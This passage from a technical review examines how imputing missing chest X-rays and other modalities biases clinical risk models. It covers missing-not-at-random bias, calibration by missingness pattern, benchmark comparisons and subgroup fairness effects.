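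Methods that learn from outcomes can partly avoid the bias. M3Care and PRIMO have no reconstruction loss, and they train on the outcomes of patients who lack a modality. This can move their imputed representations towards values that predict risk correctly, even if those values describe the missing X-rays badly. Le Morvan and colleagues' theorem about flexible models and unlimited data also covers most learned estimates. SMIL benefits less because it evaluates each training step by its predictions for complete samples. As with fixed fills, the bias is most harmful when a model has trained only on real X-rays.

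### Why similar patients share the bias

The idea behind M3Care is that patients who are alike in one modality tend to be alike in others. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the way doctors draw on similar cases. But a patient can only borrow X-ray features from someone who had an X-ray. In simplified form, the estimate for patient i is

$$\hat z_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\,R_j = 1} S_{ij}\, z_j}{\sum_{j:\,R_j = 1} S_{ij}}$$

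As the dataset grows and the neighbours become more alike, this average approaches $\mu_1(x)$, the same value that minimizing squared error gives. In the example of 100 patients, all the potential neighbours already have identical records, so a better similarity measure can't help, and the imputed value is still 1.6. When doctors X-ray one patient but not another with the same record, their decision is evidence that the patients' lungs differ, and averaging over neighbours ignores it.

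GLR-MM blends a neighbour-based estimate with one from the patient's own data. Blending estimates this way can reduce random error, but it can't remove a bias that both estimates share.

Neighbours can also be scarce. M3Care compares patients within a batch. In a cohort like that of Liang and colleagues, where 6.8% of patients had an X-ray, a batch of 64 would include about four patients with one. The imputed representation, and therefore the predicted risk, could then depend on which other patients are in the batch. Zhang and colleagues tested M3Care on eye-disease data, in one case with 832 patients and six modalities. Their results don't show how well it would work when most patients have no X-ray.

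### An estimate adds no information about the patient

Suppose now that MAR holds and that the network has learned exactly the right distribution. An imputed X-ray is still a calculation from the patient's observed data, perhaps with random numbers added. For patients without an X-ray, this means that

$$P(Y \mid x, \hat z, R = 0) = P(Y \mid x, R = 0)$$

An X-ray imputed from a patient's record adds no information about the patient beyond what the record contains, so a model that receives both can do no better than the best possible model that receives the record alone.

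PRIMO's results illustrate this limit. Madaan and colleagues used an older version of the MIMIC intensive-care data. They treated basic facts such as age, admission type and chronic conditions as one modality and hourly measurements as the other, then hid the measurements at random for half of the patients. A model given only the basic facts predicted respiratory diagnoses with 56.2% accuracy, and a model given both modalities reached 68.2%. PRIMO scored 55.0% when the measurements were missing, so it recovered none of the difference, as should be expected of a sound method. Its more useful output may be the spread of its predictions across draws, which indicates how much the missing measurements could change a patient's predicted risk.

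*MUST* separates the information two modalities share from the information specific to each. If the genetic data are missing, the model calculates the shared part from the tissue slide and uses diffusion to generate the part specific to the genetic data. By design, the slide doesn't contain that specific part, so diffusion can only generate a version typical of patients with a similar shared part.

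Imputation can still improve a model by helping it learn. It lets a network that needs every input train on patients with incomplete data. The real X-rays can also serve as training targets. A hospital may have thousands of X-rays but only a few hundred deaths, and learning to predict X-ray features from other patients' data can teach a network which combinations of fever, oxygen level and blood counts suggest lung disease. In *MuteBench* (2026), three models trained on heart tracings whose gaps a diffusion model had filled scored 0.001 to 0.038 higher in AUROC than the same models trained on zero-filled tracings. These gaps were within a modality, where the surrounding signal gives the imputer much more information than it has when the whole modality is missing.

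*REMIND* (2026) warns that the extra task of reconstructing missing modalities can also introduce instability and noise that hurt the main prediction, and that some methods need a separate network for each missing-modality case. *MoRA* (Shi, Kim and colleagues) calls imputation "extremely non-robust" when there are only two or three modalities. It replaces missing images and text with blank inputs instead, but its experiments don't compare this with any imputation method.

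### The risk at an average is not the average risk

Squared error causes another problem even under MAR, because it produces an average, and an average patient may not exist. Suppose the risk of death is 1% at z = 0, 5% at z = 1 and 40% at z = 2. A patient without an X-ray is equally likely to have z = 0 or z = 2. The correct average latent value is 1, so the model predicts a risk of 5%. The true risk, given what is known about the patient, is halfway between 1% and 40%:

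$$E[f(z) \mid x] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40\%) = 20.5\%, \qquad f\big(E[z \mid x]\big) = f(1) = 5\%$$

This is the same curvature problem that mean filling has, and a more accurate estimate of the average doesn't fix it. The remedy is to average the risks instead of the latent values, as PRIMO does with K draws:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x, z^{(k)}\big)$$

A single draw is not enough because it would give some patients a risk of 1% and others 40% by chance, although the hospital has the same information about all of them. In its equations, *MUST* calculates each risk from one reconstructed representation, so its predictions could vary in this way.

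Averaging over draws solves only the curvature problem. The table shows the results of both approaches for the 100 patients with identical records, first when a lottery decides who gets an X-ray and then when doctors choose as before. The calculations assume that a model trained on real X-rays has learned the correct risks, and that risk rises linearly from z = 1 to z = 2.

| For patients without an X-ray | X-rays by lottery | Doctors act on unrecorded signs |
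|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20.5% | 8.8% |
| Predicted from the average latent value | 5% | 26% |
| Predicted by averaging over many draws | 20.5% | 32.2% |

When MAR fails, averaging risk predictions over draws of the missing latent value produces a larger error than predicting from the average latent value. Predicting from the average understates risk because risk is a convex function of the latent value, but it also overstates risk because the imputation is learned from X-rayed patients, who are sicker. These two errors partly cancel. Averaging over draws removes the understatement, so nothing offsets the overstatement.

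### Can a health record produce an X-ray?

*DrFuse* (Yao, Yin et al., 2024) argues that generating an accurate X-ray from a health record is infeasible. A record covers the patient's conditions, history and treatment, but it doesn't describe their anatomy in enough detail. For example, blood test results don't show the outline of the heart or the position of an old scar.

DrFuse therefore learns a shared representation of what the record and the X-ray have in common, and a distinct representation of what only one of them contains, instead of generating the missing image. It is trained on patients with both modalities to match the shared representation from the record to the one from the X-ray. If there is no X-ray, the model uses the record's shared representation and gives the X-ray's distinct representation no weight. This still assumes that the match holds for patients who were never X-rayed,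 but the model doesn't have to generate information that the record lacks.

The argument against imputing realistic images is stronger than the argument against imputing latent representations. A latent representation needs only the features that matter for the outcome, and a record may predict some of those quite well. But features predicted from the record add no information to it, so the imputed representation can't make up for the missing anatomy.

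*Addressing Asynchronicity in Clinical Multimodal Fusion via Individualized Chest X-ray Generation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came soon after DrFuse and shares four of DrFuse's five authors. It uses a diffusion model to combine the anatomy in a patient's earlier X-ray with information about disease progression from the record since that X-ray, producing an updated latent representation. In one case, a patient's lungs were clear at first and severely diseased 34 hours later, and the generated image showed the change.

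This works around the DrFuse argument more than it rebuts it. The study included only intensive-care stays with at least one X-ray, so it doesn't address patients who never had one. Its tests also support the original claim. Without a generated image, the model predicted deaths with an AUPRC of 0.503. Adding an image generated from both the earlier X-ray and the record raised this to 0.523, but an image generated without the earlier X-ray gave 0.494. These differences are small, given that repeated runs varied by about 0.01.

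The gain of 0.020 probably comes from extra training data. The diffusion model learned from pairs of X-rays taken more than 12 hours apart, and the record encoder learned to predict the findings on the later X-ray. The gain can't come from new information about the patient, because the model already had the earlier X-ray and the record.

Kyung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting Temporal Changes in a Patient's Chest X-ray Images*, tested the same idea on pairs of X-rays taken up to two days apart. They used a separate classifier to look for ten common findings in the generated images and compared its output with the labels for the real follow-up X-rays.

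| Image given to the classifier | AUROC, findings unchanged | AUROC, findings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real follow-up X-ray | 0.905 | 0.722 |
| Earlier X-ray, reused | 0.902 | 0.558 |
| Generated X-ray (better version) | 0.844 | 0.580 |

When the findings had changed, using a generated X-ray closed only about 13% of the gap between reusing the old X-ray and taking a new one, and when they hadn't, it did worse than reusing the old one. About 70% of the test pairs were unchanged, so reusing the old image was more accurate overall, at 0.798 against 0.764. Kyung and colleagues point out that reusing the image has a built-in advantage in unchanged cases, but a hospital wouldn't know in advance which cases those were.

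The results of both studies also depend on why doctors ordered the second X-ray. If doctors tend to repeat an X-ray when they suspect a change, the training pairs will contain more change than occurs in other patients with similar records. The generator would then predict too much change for patients whose doctors saw no reason for another X-ray. Routine daily X-rays would reduce this bias, but neither study measured the bias.

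### Invented and missing findings

A generated image can look realistic and still show the wrong disease. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari trained networks to convert brain scans from one type of MRI to another. One network, CycleGAN, learns to make its output resemble a collection of real images of the target type and doesn't need paired scans of the same patient. It removed tumours from patients' scans when that collection contained too few tumours, and added them to scans of healthy brains when it contained too many. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret such images directly.

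The networks' output followed from their training objective, because matching a collection of images includes matching how often it shows disease. The same problem arises when an image generator learns from patients with R = 1. If doctors mostly X-ray people whose lungs concern them, a generator that matches the available X-rays will tend to show disease in the lungs of people who didn't need an X-ray. The experiment used brain scans and deliberately unbalanced data, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens with chest X-rays.

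Training problems can also distort the images. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025), a paper on brain tumour segmentation, warns of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of images. Such a generator would probably omit rare findings first.

The newer X-ray generators also lose details. In one of Kyung and colleagues' examples, the real X-ray shows two medical devices and the generated one shows only one. The generators can also alter features that should stay the same between two X-rays of one person. A classifier that infers patients' recorded race from X-rays had an AUROC of 0.97 on the real follow-up images and 0.83 on the generated ones. The correlation between estimated and recorded age fell from 0.72 to 0.55. An image that no longer matches the patient's age may have lost other individual features.

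Standard quality scores can miss such errors. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which both X-ray studies report, compares the generated images with real ones as collections. Shuffling the generated X-rays among the patients would leave the score unchanged, although nearly every patient would then have an X-ray generated for someone else. The AUROC for findings compares images patient by patient, but it combines invented findings with missed ones. A radiologist could count the two separately, and Yao, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that expert evaluation would be more informative than their automated measures.

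Errors in latent-space imputation are difficult for a doctor to check because the method produces no image to examine. If the model imputes a pneumonia the patient doesn't have, the error may exist only as slight differences in 256 numbers, which raise the patient's predicted risk.

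## How imputation has been tested on hospital records and chest X-rays

Researchers test imputation either by hiding data they hold (designed masking) or by using records whose gaps arose in ordinary care (natural missingness). With designed masking, they know what the missing data contain, but they also decide why the data are missing. The reasons are real in natural missingness, but because nobody knows the missing content, researchers can only score the predicted outcome.

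### Hidden data and real gaps

The simplest designed masking is random. Sharma and colleagues removed each of five modalities with a fixed probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, regardless of the patient's other data. If a patient would have lost all five, which happens about 3% of the time at the 50% setting, they restored one at random. This is a fair way to rank models, but it makes the data missing completely at random (MCAR) by construction.

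Researchers can imitate the other mechanisms by hiding data according to a rule. For example, they can hide X-rays based on recorded oxygen levels to imitate MAR, or based on what the X-rays show to imitate MNAR.

The opacity example from the discussion of fixed fills shows how much the choice of which X-rays to hide matters. In that example, 60% of the 300 X-rayed patients had an opacity, and the risk of death was 30% with an opacity and 5% without one. To test mean filling, researchers can hide X-rays only from these 300 patients. They might hide half of the X-rays at random, or hide 90% of the clear ones and 10% of those with an opacity.

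| Patients without an X-ray | Number | Risk predicted after mean filling | Actual risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the real X-rays hidden at random | 150 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Mostly clear X-rays hidden | 126 | 28.3% | 8.6% | 19.7 points |
| Patients whom doctors did not X-ray | 700 | 20% | 5.7% | 14.3 points |

Masking data at random reveals no error in mean imputation. Masking by the rule does reveal an error, but its size depends on the rule, which the researchers made up. Neither test reveals the model's 14.3-point error for patients whom doctors chose not to X-ray.

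Results also depend on when the data are removed. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) masks modalities only after training. It switches off every part of the network that needs the missing modality and reweights the rest, without retraining. This resembles an X-ray machine breaking down after a hospital has installed the model. Sharma and colleagues also masked data during training, so their model could learn to handle gaps. A larger drop in performance when data are masked only after training may only mean that the model wasn't trained on incomplete data.

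### Good rankings with wrong risks

Most of these tests report AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks patients. In the opacity example, the model that uses mean filling predicts risks of 30% for patients with a visible opacity, 20% for those without an X-ray and 5% for those with clear lungs. The correct risks are 30%, 5.7% and 5%. Both sets of predictions rank the three groups in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.70.

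The Brier score does separate them, at 0.081 for the correct risks and 0.096 for the mean-filled ones. Predicting the average risk of 10% for everyone would score 0.090, so by this measure the mean-filled model is worse than no model, despite its ranking.

When few patients have the outcome, AUROC can also change little even if the ranking changes in ways that matter. In *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026), the AUROC of RedCore, one of the models tested, fell from 0.917 to 0.910 as the share of missing modalities rose from 56% to 90%, while its AUPRC fell from 0.672 to 0.624. AUPRC also depends only on ranking, though, so it would not have revealed the error in the opacity example.

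Any score that averages over all patients gives little weight to rare missingness patterns. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness*, make this precise. A model trained on everyone minimises the average of the squared errors for each pattern, weighted by how common the pattern is:

$$\sum_r P(R = r)\; E\big[(Y - \hat p)^2 \mid R = r\big]$$

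They prove that, under mild conditions, whenever the resulting rule differs from the best rule for pattern r, patients with that pattern pay for it with extra squared error of at least

$$E\big[(\hat p_{\text{pooled}} - \hat p_{\text{best}})^2 \mid R = r\big]$$

The loss in accuracy disappears if the model is flexible enough to match the best rule for every pattern of missing modalities at once. If it isn't, the resulting errors may barely affect the overall score. In Liang and colleagues' cohort, 6.5% of patients had all four modalities. If a model overstated the risk of each of these patients by 10 percentage points, its overall Brier score would rise by only 0.00065.

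### Calibration by pattern

Calibration by pattern reveals errors that these scores miss. For the $n_r$ patients with pattern r, the estimated bias is

$$\hat b(r) = \frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i:\,R_i = r}(\hat p_i - y_i)$$

For the 700 patients without X-rays, this gives 20% minus 5.7%, or 14.3 percentage points. The calculation uses predictions, outcomes and a list of who had an X-ray, all of which a hospital has. It doesn't need the missing X-rays or any assumption about why they are missing.

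The main limit is the number of patients. The next table uses the 4,000 test patients from Liang and colleagues. The margin is the 95% range of chance variation around the readmission rate, so a calibration check could not reliably detect an error smaller than the margin. The last column gives their full model's AUROC for each pattern. R again lists structured record, X-ray, discharge summary and radiology report.

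| R | Test patients | Margin for the readmission rate | AUROC for readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 928 | ±2.2 points | 0.723 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 466 | ±2.6 points | 0.820 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 499 | ±2.9 points | 0.665 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1,836 | ±1.6 points | 0.809 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 16 | about ±16 points | 0.250 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 254 | ±5.0 points | 0.822 |

A 14-point error would be obvious in any of the five large groups. In the group of 16, probably only two patients returned to hospital, too few for either the calibration or the AUROC of 0.250 to be reliable.

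The overall AUROC is 0.773, but it ranges from 0.665 to 0.822 across missingness patterns, even with the smallest group excluded. The per-pattern figures measure how well the model ranks patients who share a pattern, not whether its predicted risks are too high or too low for, say, patients who lack only the X-ray.

Calibration by pattern has limits too. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group, so it helps to repeat the check separately for patients with low and high predicted risks. A failed check doesn't show whether the cause is the imputation, the prediction model or a change in the patients. A model can also pass when the filled-in X-ray values are quite wrong, as the flexible model with mean filling does in the opacity example.

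### Mean and zero filling in MIMIC-IV

Liang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of methods that fill in a whole missing modality with fixed values. They tested three approaches on patients whose data were naturally incomplete: mean filling, zero filling with masking (which lets the model distinguish an absent modality from a present one), and their own model. The last row shows the Brier score from giving every patient the cohort's average risk, and is not from their results.

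| Method | Readmission: AUROC | AUPRC | Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | AUPRC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | 0.680 | 0.280 | 0.1173 | 0.765 | 0.115 | 0.0376 |
| Zero filling with masking | 0.706 | 0.310 | 0.1134 | 0.788 | 0.138 | 0.0364 |
| Full model | 0.773 | 0.418 | 0.0998 | 0.868 | 0.320 | 0.0278 |
| Average risk for everyone | 0.5 | – | about 0.119 | 0.5 | – | about 0.033 |

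For later intensive care, both fills rank patients fairly well but have worse Brier scores than predicting the same risk for every patient. A well-calibrated model can't do worse than a constant prediction, apart from chance, so the fills' predicted risks were probably miscalibrated. The comparison assumes that the test patients had about the same 3.4% rate of intensive care as the whole cohort. With 4,000 test patients, a somewhat higher rate could account for much of the gap, so the result suggests miscalibration but doesn't establish it.

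The two methods may have filled in the same value. They did if the baselines used the same standardised scores as the full model, where zero is the mean. The 0.026 advantage in readmission AUROC would then have come from giving the model information about what was missing.

The larger gap, between the fills and the full model, is even harder to interpret. The full model uses the missingness pattern, is trained to reconstruct hidden modalities, corrects the average error for each pattern, recalibrates its risks and averages three separately trained networks. Adding only the pattern-aware fusion step to the zero-filling model raised the readmission AUROC by 0.029, less than half of the total gain of 0.067, and that step changes the network as well as its treatment of missing data. The total gain therefore doesn't measure the performance lost by assuming MAR.

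These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the version published at the language-processing conference EMNLP, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025) reported gains over the best competing model of up to 13.8% for readmission and 13.1% for intensive care. The full model's AUROC fell from 0.866 in an earlier version from September 2025 to 0.773 in the revision for readmission, and from 0.982 to 0.868 for intensive care. The AUROC of the simplest model, which uses simple filling, barely changed, going from 0.717 to 0.706 for readmission and from 0.801 to 0.788 for intensive care. The full model's advantage over simple filling therefore fell by more than half.

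The September version also predicted death in hospital from inputs that included discharge summaries. Doctors write these at the end of a stay, so the text may well reveal whether the patient died. The revision covers only patients discharged alive and predicts death within the next 90 days. Only the revised figures should be used.

### CareBench

Yin and colleagues compared 14 fusion models with single-modality models. They ran each on all 26,947 intensive-care stays and on the 7,149 with a chest X-ray. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, the remaining length of stay, and which of 25 conditions the patient had (phenotyping).

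Eight of the fusion models can handle a missing X-ray, and the other six receive zeros in its place. The table shows AUPRC for some of the models. InfoReg slows learning from the richer modality early in training so that the network also learns from the weaker one. AUG gives the weaker modality extra training. Flex-MoE selects among several specialised sub-networks according to which modalities are available.

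| Model | If the X-ray is absent | Phenotyping: all have X-rays | Phenotyping: most lack X-rays | Death: all have X-rays | Death: most lack X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Uses only the record anyway | 0.472 | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.504 |
| Late fusion | Zeros | 0.489 | 0.485 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
| AUG | Zeros | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.474 | 0.503 |
| InfoReg | Zeros | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.480 | 0.511 |
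| M3Care | Estimate from similar patients | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.445 | 0.499 |
| SMIL | Mix of typical profiles | 0.456 | 0.447 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| DrFuse | Features shared with the record | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| MedFuse | Leaves it out | 0.478 | 0.469 | 0.472 | 0.508 |
| Flex-MoE | Other sub-networks | 0.485 | 0.484 | 0.438 | 0.507 |

Scores from the two cohorts can't be compared directly, because the patients differ and the models had nearly four times as many to learn from in the cohort where most patients lack X-rays. Every fusion model predicted death better in that cohort, but so did the Transformer that never uses X-rays. A fairer measure is each model's lead over this record-only Transformer in the same cohort. For phenotyping, the best lead fell from 0.023 in the smaller cohort to 0.009 in the larger one.

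Yin and colleagues conclude that the benefits of adding X-rays degrade rapidly when many are missing, unless the model is designed for incomplete data. But the lead should shrink even if imputation does no harm, because only 26.5% of the patients in the larger cohort have an X-ray that could improve their predictions. If each of them benefited as much as before, the lead would be roughly 0.006. This estimate is crude because AUPRC doesn't average neatly across groups, but it suggests that the smaller share of patients with X-rays is enough to explain why the lead is only 0.009.

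The scores also don't support their claim that specialised designs are essential. They say MedFuse, M3Care and HEALNet beat both the record-only baseline and the zero-filled models in most cases. But on AUPRC for phenotyping and death, these three beat the Transformer in only two of six comparisons. InfoReg, with only zeros in place of the missing data, had the highest AUPRC for death and tied with M3Care for phenotyping.

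Of the 14 models, the six with zero filling averaged 0.482 for phenotyping in the larger cohort, and the eight designed for missing data averaged 0.473. The zero-filled group's lead was 0.012 with complete X-rays and narrowed to 0.008 in the larger cohort, so the specialised designs may help slightly, but other differences between the models matter more. This fits the argument that a capable model can learn to recognise a crude fill if it trains on filled data, as these models did.

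Yin and colleagues also hid between 0% and 80% of the X-rays. As more were hidden, InfoReg and AUG lost accuracy more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care, which were designed for missing modalities. The researchers attribute this to InfoReg and AUG keeping the hospital record from dominating training. They don't state how they chose which X-rays to hide. If they chose at random, the experiment doesn't test the methods under MAR or MNAR.

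Average scores also don't show that a missing X-ray matters much more for some conditions than for others. For conduction disorders, a group of heart-rhythm problems, a model using only X-rays had an AUPRC of 0.648, compared with 0.508 for the record-only Transformer and 0.694 for the two combined. One plausible reason is that pacemakers are visible on X-rays. For sepsis, the X-ray model scored 0.417 and the Transformer 0.566, and the best combination added only 0.010, so a missing X-ray matters little. A model that imputes X-rays well enough for predicting sepsis may therefore be no help in predicting conduction disorders.

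CareBench ranks complete systems on realistic data. Its scores combine patients with and without X-rays, so they can't show whether a model misjudges risk for patients without X-rays. The benchmark also doesn't compare different ways of filling in missing data within the same network.

### Changing only the reason for missing data

To learn whether violating MAR matters, researchers have to keep the patients, the model and the amount of missing data the same and change only the reason. Digitale and colleagues came close to this with structured data from 886 children on ventilators, covering 1,220 intubations. About 18% of the values were missing. The researchers filled these gaps, mostly from earlier and later measurements, to make a complete dataset, then hid values again under five mechanisms:

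| Mechanism | What decides whether a value is missing |
|---|---|
| MCAR | Chance alone |
| MAR | Observed values |
| Weak MNAR | Observed values, with twice the weight of the missing ones |
| Moderate MNAR | Observed and missing values equally |
| Strong MNAR | Missing values alone |

They repeated this for three amounts of missing data, averaging 9.6%, 18.1% and 35.9% of all values, and made 20 datasets for each combination. That gave 300 datasets for each of two outcomes: whether the child would come off the ventilator successfully, and blood pressure four hours later.

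The amount of missing data affected both imputation and prediction more than the missingness mechanism did. Results were similar under MCAR, MAR and MNAR, even though the statistical imputation methods are valid in theory only under the first two. This is the best evidence from hospital records that violating the MAR assumption can be fairly harmless.

Digitale and colleagues suggest that repeated measurements may explain the result. Each row of their data included values from the two previous four-hour periods. If a high heart rate is missing because it is high, the reading from four hours earlier probably contains most of the lost information, so the data are close to MAR in practice. This limits how far the result extends to X-rays, because a patient who has never had an X-ray has no earlier image to use.

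The repeated measurements also explain why the simplest method, carrying the last observation forward, had the lowest imputation error in every scenario. On a scale where each variable has a variance of 1, its mean squared error was 0.41 lower on average than that of mean filling. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, improved on mean filling by 0.33, and two regression-based methods by 0.26 and 0.22. Carrying values forward worked best for variables that change slowly. The way the researchers completed the data may have favored this method somewhat, but it was still among the best when they checked only originally recorded values.

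More accurate imputation didn't always lead to better predictions. Mean filling was the least accurate way to recover the missing values, yet boosted decision trees predicted successful removal of the ventilator almost as well with it as with values carried forward. Mean filling's relative performance dropped with LASSO, a type of linear model. This matches the theory that constant fills work better with flexible models than with rigid ones.

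The researchers evaluated the models mainly by AUROC and balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which a model correctly identifies successes and failures). They also gave extra weight to the rarer outcome during training, which can shift predicted risks. The similar scores across missingness mechanisms therefore don't show that the predicted risks were equally well calibrated.

Another comparison found a larger effect. *Learning from Missing EHR Data*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement.org, summarises an evaluation by Bhandari and Tyagi (2026) on several datasets, including MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and P12, another collection of intensive-care records. Bhandari and Tyagi hid numerical measurements under MCAR, MAR and MNAR, and performance dropped more noticeably under MNAR. Two models that handle gaps internally were more stable than a baseline that relied on imputation. Imputation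 only sometimes did as well.

The models in the comparison with imputation differ in design as well as in how they handle missing data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imputation. Bhandari and Tyagi also found that imputed data looked less like the original data as gaps increased. This is a concern for anyone analysing the imputed values, but it isn't evidence of worse predictions, because imputed values that are easy to tell from real ones can distort the data and still help a flexible model.

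*Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) uses MIMIC-IV and eICU to compare missingness mechanisms when whole modalities are missing. Its models kept an AUROC of about 0.85 with up to 50% of the data missing under MCAR, but only up to 30% under MNAR, which suggests that the mechanism can matter a good deal. This setting is closer to missing X-rays and notes than the study of children on ventilators was.

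But a lower AUROC under MNAR isn't necessarily due to biased imputation. Removing the most informative data makes prediction harder for every method, including a perfect one. MNAR can also make prediction easier, as in the opacity example. To separate bias from lost information, researchers would need to compare each model with the best possible predictions under the same missingness mechanism. Catoire and colleagues could do that in their simulations because they wrote the outcome formula themselves, but the best possible predictions for hospital records are unknown.

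### Missing notes, missing reports and mode filling

Bhandari and Tyagi also hid entire modalities, and models generally lost more accuracy without clinical notes than without some of the measurements. A note can include a doctor's judgement and describe how the illness developed, both of which are hard to infer from blood pressure and laboratory values.

*Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026) suggests the same thing. Its researchers gave models either notes or measurements, and their method outperformed competing models more consistently when given only notes. They infer that rebuilding measurements from notes is more stable than rebuilding notes from measurements. This evidence is indirect because they tested how well the models predicted outcomes, not how closely rebuilt notes matched real ones. Notes may simply be more useful for predicting those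 outcomes.

Neither result is specific to radiology reports, and few studies have directly tested imputing missing reports. Sharma and colleagues probably hid some radiology reports, since their text collection contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports, and they used only data from the first 24 hours of each stay. But they hid all five modalities at the same rate, so they didn't measure the effect of losing reports alone.

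Liang and colleagues' results for each pattern of missing data can't fill this gap, because each pattern occurs in different patients. Their model had a readmission AUROC of 0.809 for patients with a record, discharge summary and report, and 0.665 for those who lacked only the report. But it also did better for patients with only a record (0.723) than for those with a record and a discharge summary (0.665). A discharge summary is unlikely to make prediction worse, so the groups must differ in other ways. A proper test would take patients who have reports, hide the reports and compare several ways of filling them in.

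Mode filling has had little direct testing either. Digitale and colleagues used it for only 6 of the 182 variables they imputed and counted it as part of mean filling, so their results provide almost no evidence about mode filling itself. The earlier comparison by Bertsimas and colleagues tested mode filling separately, but on ordinary variables rather than whole clinical modalities.

### Which results test the MAR assumption

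The table groups the main comparisons by what differed between the scores. A comparison tests whether MAR matters only if the reason for missing data changes and everything else stays the same.

| Study | Source of the gaps | What changed | Use as evidence about MAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitale and colleagues | Hidden values | The reason, separately from the amount and the method | Direct, but for single values with repeated measurements |
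| Bhandari and Tyagi | Hidden measurements | The reason, the amount and the model | Partly direct, for numerical measurements |
| *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* | Hidden modalities | The reason (MCAR or MNAR), the amount and the model | Indirect, since it has no MAR condition |
| Sharma and colleagues | Modalities hidden at random | The amount and the model | None |
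| Liang and colleagues | Natural | The fill or the whole model | None; ranks systems |
| Yin and colleagues | Natural, plus hidden X-rays | The whole model and the amount | None; ranks systems |

Researchers could test imputation of chest X-rays on patients who all have one. They would hide the same share of images in two ways, once based on recorded oxygen levels and once based on what the images show, and train the same network with the same imputation method each time. They would check calibration separately for patients whose X-rays were hidden and those whose X-rays were not. Because they would still have the hidden images, they could also measure how much of any error came from the imputed content and how much from losing the information.

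## Effects on patient groups and on explanations

The error from a fixed fill can differ between patient groups. If a group has less access to imaging, a missing X-ray is weaker evidence that its members are healthy. Filling also affects explanations, because software that lists the reasons for a predicted risk can cite a test the patient never had.

### One fill for two groups

In the hospital from the discussion of fixed fills, 200 of 1,000 patients have an opacity. Doctors X-ray 90% of those patients and 15% of the others, based on a suspicion they don't record. These 1,000 patients are group A. Group B is the same size and has just as much disease, but doctors X-ray its members half as often (45% and 7.5%), perhaps because their local clinic can't take X-rays at night. In both groups, the risk of death is 30% with an opacity and 5% without one.

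| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an opacity | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| X-rayed | 300 | 150 |
| X-rayed, with an opacity | 180 (60%) | 90 (60%) |
| No X-ray | 700 | 850 |
| No X-ray, with an opacity | 20 (2.9%) | 110 (12.9%) |
| No X-ray, died | 40 (5.7%) | 70 (8.2%) |

The share of X-rays showing an opacity is the same in both groups, so the images do not reveal the problem. Among patients without X-rays, group B has more than five times as many opacities.

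| Method | Predicted risk without an X-ray | Error, group A | Error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fill, model trained on real X-rays | 20% | +14.3 points | +11.8 points |
| "No opacity" fill, same model | 5% | −0.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Mean fill, flexible model retrained on both groups | 7.1% | +1.4 points | −1.1 points |
| The same, with group membership as an input | 5.7% in A, 8.2% in B | 0 | 0 |

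The flexible model corrected every error in the earlier example, but here it learns one death rate for everyone without an X-ray (110 deaths among 1,550 patients). It passes a check of calibration by pattern while overstating the risk in group A and understating it in group B. Finding this error requires a check by pattern and group together, with G for the group:

$$b(r, g) = E[\hat p - Y \mid R = r, G = g]$$

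This error arises because access to X-rays is unequal and doctors also choose patients by signs that they don't record. Unequal access alone wouldn't cause it. If a lottery chose 30% of group A and 15% of group B for X-rays, 20% of the remaining patients in each group would have an opacity, and the same imputed value would suit both groups.

Missing X-rays would lead to unequal review of the two groups even if the predicted risks were correct. Suppose a ward reviews everyone with a predicted risk above 15%. If every patient had an X-ray, the ward would review all 200 patients with an opacity in each group. With the X-rays that exist, a model with no systematic error would lead the ward to review 180 of these patients in group A and 90 in group B. No imputation method can remove this difference, because the hospital lacks the information that would identify the other patients.

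### Similar accuracy, different patients missed

In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022), Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether the choice of imputation method affects some groups more than others. "Clinical presence" is their term for the interaction between patients and the health system that produces medical data. They used the MIMIC-III records of 36,296 adults who had survived at least 24 hours in intensive care. A logistic regression predicted death within the next seven days from the latest values of 67 laboratory tests.

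The researchers compared three ways to fill in missing test results. The first inserted the median. The second, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), predicted the missing results from the patient's other results. The third, group MICE, also used the patient's group. They then ran each method again with missingness indicators added to the regression.

To see the practical effect, they assumed the hospital could offer extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The last two columns show the share of patients who died who were not in that group.

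| Method | AUROC, all patients | Black patients offered extra care | Deaths missed, Black patients | Deaths missed, other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.748 | 34.3% | 29.8% | 36.5% |
| MICE | 0.742 | 32.3% | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Group MICE | 0.738 | 15.0% | 52.0% | 35.6% |
| Median, with indicators | 0.789 | 31.7% | 22.4% | 30.0% |
| MICE, with indicators | 0.788 | 31.8% | 25.1% | 28.7% |
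| Group MICE, with indicators | 0.786 | 19.4% | 41.9% | 28.5% |

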